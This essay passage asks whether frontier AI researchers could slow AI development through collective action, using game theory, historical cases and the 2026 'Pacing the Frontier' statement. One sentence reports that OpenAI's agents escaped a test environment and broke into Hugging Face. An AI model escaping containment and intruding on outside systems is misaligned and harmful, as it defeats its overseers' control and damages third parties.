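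People who expect AI to prevent millions of deaths object that the stigma would punish researchers for saving lives. Even a person who thinks faster AI is dangerous may hesitate to shame someone who has honestly weighed the evidence and disagrees. People would more easily agree on a norm against particular acts, such as hiding bad test results or punishing a colleague who reports them. Those who want AI sooner and those who want it later could both enforce that norm, which would make it safer for a worried researcher to stay and speak.

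## Could researchers slow the field by acting together?

On the assumptions used so far, an average researcher who stopped work for six months would delay advanced AI by about eight minutes. For 2,500 researchers, half of the imagined field of 5,000, those individual delays add up to about two weeks. But if all 2,500 stopped at once, the delay would be between seven and twelve weeks. This assumes that the field's research effort would fall by 27% to 46%, as a lab's did in the earlier example when its labour was halved.

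The eight minutes assume that colleagues make up for 70% of the missing work, and they can't do that if they have stopped too. Researchers can therefore be replaceable one at a time without being replaceable together. (AI agents would keep running either way, so both totals are probably too high for late 2026.)

### Why each waits for the others

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position in the summer of 2026. AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but a lab that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by carrying on, no matter what the others do, so an agreement to slow down needs somebody to enforce it. Some researchers probably have an easier problem. They would stop if enough others did, but they don't know whether enough would.

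Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers are all worried about the pace of AI. Stopping for six months would cost each of them $100,000. If at least six stop, the field slows down, which is worth $300,000 to each of the ten, including those who kept working. One researcher's position depends on how many of the other nine stop:

| Others who stop | If she stops | If she carries on |
|---|---|---|
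| Four or fewer | Loses $100,000 | Gains nothing |
| Exactly five | Gains $200,000 | Gains nothing |
| Six or more | Gains $200,000 | Gains $300,000 |

Each of the ten researchers is better off stopping only if exactly five others stop, and stopping is worth the risk only if she thinks the chance of that is above one in three. If the others decide independently and all have the same probability of stopping, the chance is never above 26%. So all ten carry on, although any six of them would each be $200,000 better off if they stopped together.

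A less selfish researcher would count the benefit to all ten, which is $3 million, and would stop if the chance that exactly five colleagues stop were above 1 in 30. If she thinks each colleague has a 20% chance of stopping, that chance is under 2%, so she would wait. If she thinks each has a 30% chance, it rises to 7%, and she would stop. A fairly small change in what she believes about her colleagues can therefore change her decision, and their decisions can depend in the same way on what they believe about her.

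### Scientists who held back

In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing research on nuclear chain reactions, because he feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and others then saw little point in withholding their own results.

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he had to persuade only a few people at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi's measurements showed that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but agreed not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured much higher absorption in graphite, probably because his samples were impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mostly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged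 and bombed.

If Bothe had seen Fermi's result, he might have looked for the impurities. But historians dispute how much the secrecy slowed Germany. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did identify the problem, and some historians think the army knew that pure graphite would work but considered it too expensive. Germany also spent a tiny fraction of what the United States did, so it would probably not have had a bomb by 1945 in any case. The secrecy also helped the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

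Fermi and Szilard kept a result from a rival while continuing their own research. Biologists have gone further with mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody make any. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, who gave up the work.

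Stopping was easier for these biologists than it would be for AI researchers. Only a few laboratories were doing the work, a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and no company depended on selling one. The biologists could also continue most of their other research.

### Employees who made demands

Employees of technology companies have usually organised against a particular project or decision. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gave an early account of these campaigns. The best known was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

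Other companies took over the work. Palantir became the main contractor, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The employees changed who did the work and perhaps delayed it while the Pentagon switched suppliers, but they didn't stop it. Belfield suggests that staff can act as a veto player, someone whose agreement a change requires, but Google's staff had something like a veto only within Google.

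OpenAI's employees acted together in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the board left.

The OpenAI employees had several advantages. Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, so their threat to quit was believable and they would have lost little by carrying it out. Nearly everyone signed, so nobody had to fear standing out. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. They wanted only one decision, which a handful of people could make overnight.

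Belfield explains the success of such campaigns partly by bargaining power, the ability to hurt the other side if it doesn't agree while avoiding harm oneself. In 2020 AI companies couldn't easily replace their staff or operate with only a few of them, and the staff could get similar jobs elsewhere. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few AI workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say in public.

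Belfield thought the future of this activism depended on whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the community would stay united. The bidding for researchers in 2025 and 2026 suggests that demand for the best-known ones still exceeded supply. Unity is harder to maintain. In 2020, many AI researchers had met at the same few conferences, but OpenAI alone now has thousands of employees, many of whom own shares that might lose value in a slowdown.

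A bigger problem is that researchers' most effective threat against one lab, leaving for another company, doesn't work against the whole field. OpenAI's employees could all threaten to move to Microsoft, where they would have continued the same research. People who want to slow AI everywhere have to stop doing the research, which is a much greater sacrifice, and persuade people at rival labs to do the same.

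### Pacing the Frontier

The largest attempt to unite employees of rival labs began on 28 July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. It says AI could make the future dramatically better, though this isn't guaranteed. The signatories write that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for people to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need a way to gain time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole.

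The signatories then ask only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. They don't ask any lab to slow down now, and signing doesn't commit anyone to stop work, refuse a task or resign.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatures after its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Of those who signed, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to a copy of the list posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total passed 1,300 within a week, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a statement from a member of Congress. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later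 put it at 1,324.

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before resigning from Anthropic.

Most employees didn't sign. On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn and found that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The percentages are rough because LinkedIn's numbers are unreliable and the signatories included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known people signed, but that xAI was conspicuously missing.

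Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. Unlike the Google employees behind the Maven letter, who wanted their company to give something up, the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* mostly asked for something their employers said they wanted too.

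The companies' support made the statement safer to sign and harder for politicians to dismiss. But it also means the 1,300 signatures don't show how many people would act against their employer's wishes. Even with that support, 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so some employees may have thought it risky to be named.

The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Others wanted to slow down soon. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst who had talked to many signatories, says in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted only the option of a pause.

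Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, welcomed the statement but accused it of playing down the danger. He said it was as if engineers who suspected a bridge would collapse began by saying that it could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought stronger wording would have lost many signatures. A reader of his article doubted the letter would work, because employees' letters succeed when they put pressure on management, and this one was trying to change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that politicians know they don't understand the subject, so a credible public warning helps them justify acting.

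One practical reason to ask the government was competition law, which several signatories mention. It restricts agreements between rival companies, so labs that agreed to develop AI more slowly might need official permission. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing such arrangements before the government got involved. He signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge, which exists when people share a belief and know that the others share it. In the example of the ten researchers, common knowledge might raise each person's estimate from 20% to 30%.

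### What followed

The employees had asked the government to help the labs coordinate. On 3 September, five state legislators responsible for the strictest American laws on frontier AI asked the labs to act first by agreeing on a pace among themselves. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, want a framework that the labs negotiate jointly and outsiders can verify. They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can act, and that the labs have a moral responsibility to deal with dangers they set in motion.

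OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development. It did so because its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the pause isn't evidence that the employees' statement worked.

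In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei then called for a slowdown and proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call within days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

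Amodei took the name of his plan from the employees' statement, but the reasons he gave were the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI had begun to improve itself. He had also signed the statement, so it can't have first persuaded him. The statement may have made it easier for him to call for a slowdown, since he knew that hundreds of his own staff and several of his rivals' chief scientists would agree.

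The first measurable delay came in November, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also said that when a new model advances the frontier, it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for a law that would make such waiting periods compulsory, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

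Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may matter that much to Anthropic's place in the race, but could barely change when advanced AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. That is not much longer than the 1.6-day delay estimated earlier for when a single star researcher leaves.

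Lifland, who also worked on the AI 2027 forecasts, expects more from the waiting periods. If labs kept to 14 days throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and a compulsory 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, but the reasoning is plausible. Keeping the newest AI out of research slows the work that produces later models, whereas postponing one training run mostly changes when a lab uses what it has learned.

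By early December, the employees who signed had gained public support from their companies and some politicians, but no agreement that could slow every lab. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei mentions a White House accord that encourages companies to let in outside evaluators. Neither measure sets a pace for AI development, but both might help governments check whether labs were keeping to an agreed one.

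### A pledge to stop if others stop

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, two months before the statement, made a more demanding proposal. Researchers would promise to stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposal, partly inspired by mirror life, leaves both numbers open and suggests counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the frontier labs.

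Researchers would sign the pledge with their real names, which the organisers would keep secret unless enough people signed. Until then, a website would show only how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs. Signatories could withdraw before the pledge took effect if their circumstances changed. Once it took effect, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The first step would be a survey asking lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge.

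A pledge that takes effect only once enough people sign removes the risk of stopping alone. In the example of the ten researchers, a pledge requiring six signatures would bind no one if only four people signed. But once six colleagues had signed, a selfish researcher would still do better by staying out and letting them make the sacrifice. Requiring all ten signatures would solve that problem, since there would be no slowdown without her, but it would let any one person block the plan.

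The real pledge would give every lab this kind of veto. If N were 100, a thousand signatures at OpenAI would have no effect while DeepSeek had only 99. And a low N wouldn't slow research much. Suppose each lab has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them stop for six months. Research effort would fall by about 5%, delaying progress by about nine days even if nobody took over their work. A stoppage long enough to give governments time would need a much larger share of the staff, or the right people.

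Some of the practical obstacles are serious:

- **Visas.** About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, and those on common work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. For them, a six-month walkout could mean leaving the country.
- **Verification.** The organisers would have to confirm that each person works at a frontier lab without alerting the employer. The proposal's author doesn't think there is a risk-free way to do this with a work email address. Nobody could force signatories to keep their promise either.
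- **Chinese labs.** Researchers in China may face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. Leaving them out would make the pledge easier to organise, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign.

Rivals are also close behind. One commenter estimated in May that Meta and xAI trailed the leaders by two to five months. As with labs A and B in the earlier example, that gap limits the delay. If xAI were four months behind and kept going at its own pace, a walkout everywhere else would buy at most four months, however long it lasted. (It might buy more if xAI depends on copying the leaders.)

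The same limit applies to China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A walkout at American labs alone might therefore delay the field by up to a year. That would be a long time in this industry, but Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years and so probably requires an agreement with China.

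Even if the pledge never took effect, the number of signatures could be useful. Promising to give up months of work is a stronger statement than signing a letter, and politicians might take more notice. But if hardly anyone signed, perhaps because of visas or mortgages, opponents would say that the people who know AI best aren't worried. *Pacing the Frontier* doesn't show how many researchers would sign such a pledge, since its signatories gave up so little.

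### Is there a duty to organise?

Nobody can have a duty to do alone what only a group can do. But the philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers can be to blame for failing to act as a group. Her example is a subway car in which one passenger attacks another while the rest watch, though together they could easily restrain the attacker. Stephanie Collins has since argued that each person in such a situation has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act.

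Researchers are better placed to organise than Held's passengers, because they already know one another and have private ways to talk. But their case is weaker in another respect, because they disagree about whether slowing AI would save or lose lives, while every passenger can see that the attack is wrong. Held thought that when it isn't obvious what to do, people might still be to blame for not setting up a way to decide. For researchers, setting one up could mean running the survey that the conditional pledge needs, or openly discussing what evidence would justify a stoppage.

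If a researcher believes that the current pace is dangerous and that a joint slowdown would help, she seems to have a fairly strong duty to help bring one about. Being unable to change anything alone is a good reason not to make a pointless sacrifice, but it doesn't excuse her from asking colleagues whether they feel the same. How much more she should do depends on how much she would be risking. A chief scientist with a fortune in shares can more easily risk being the first to sign a public call for a slowdown, and colleagues will notice if she does. Someone whose visa depends on her job has a good excuse to wait.

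A researcher who thinks faster AI will save lives has no duty to help slow it down, and may even have reason to organise against a stoppage. In 2023, OpenAI's employees united against the board and quickly forced it to reinstate a chief executive who wanted to move fast. Employees can use their collective power to speed up AI or to slow it down, and they can also use it to benefit themselves financially.

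Some people who want AI to slow down doubt that researchers should set the pace. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the pace should depend on democratic processes rather than on individual labs. The same objection applies to a few thousand lab employees acting together. One answer is that people who refuse to work aren't forcing anyone else to stop, and that the labs already set the pace without asking the public. Wolfe suggests starting with transparency about training, internal use of models and the speed of progress, because voters and politicians can't decide well without that information. Researchers could together press their employers for this transparency without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.
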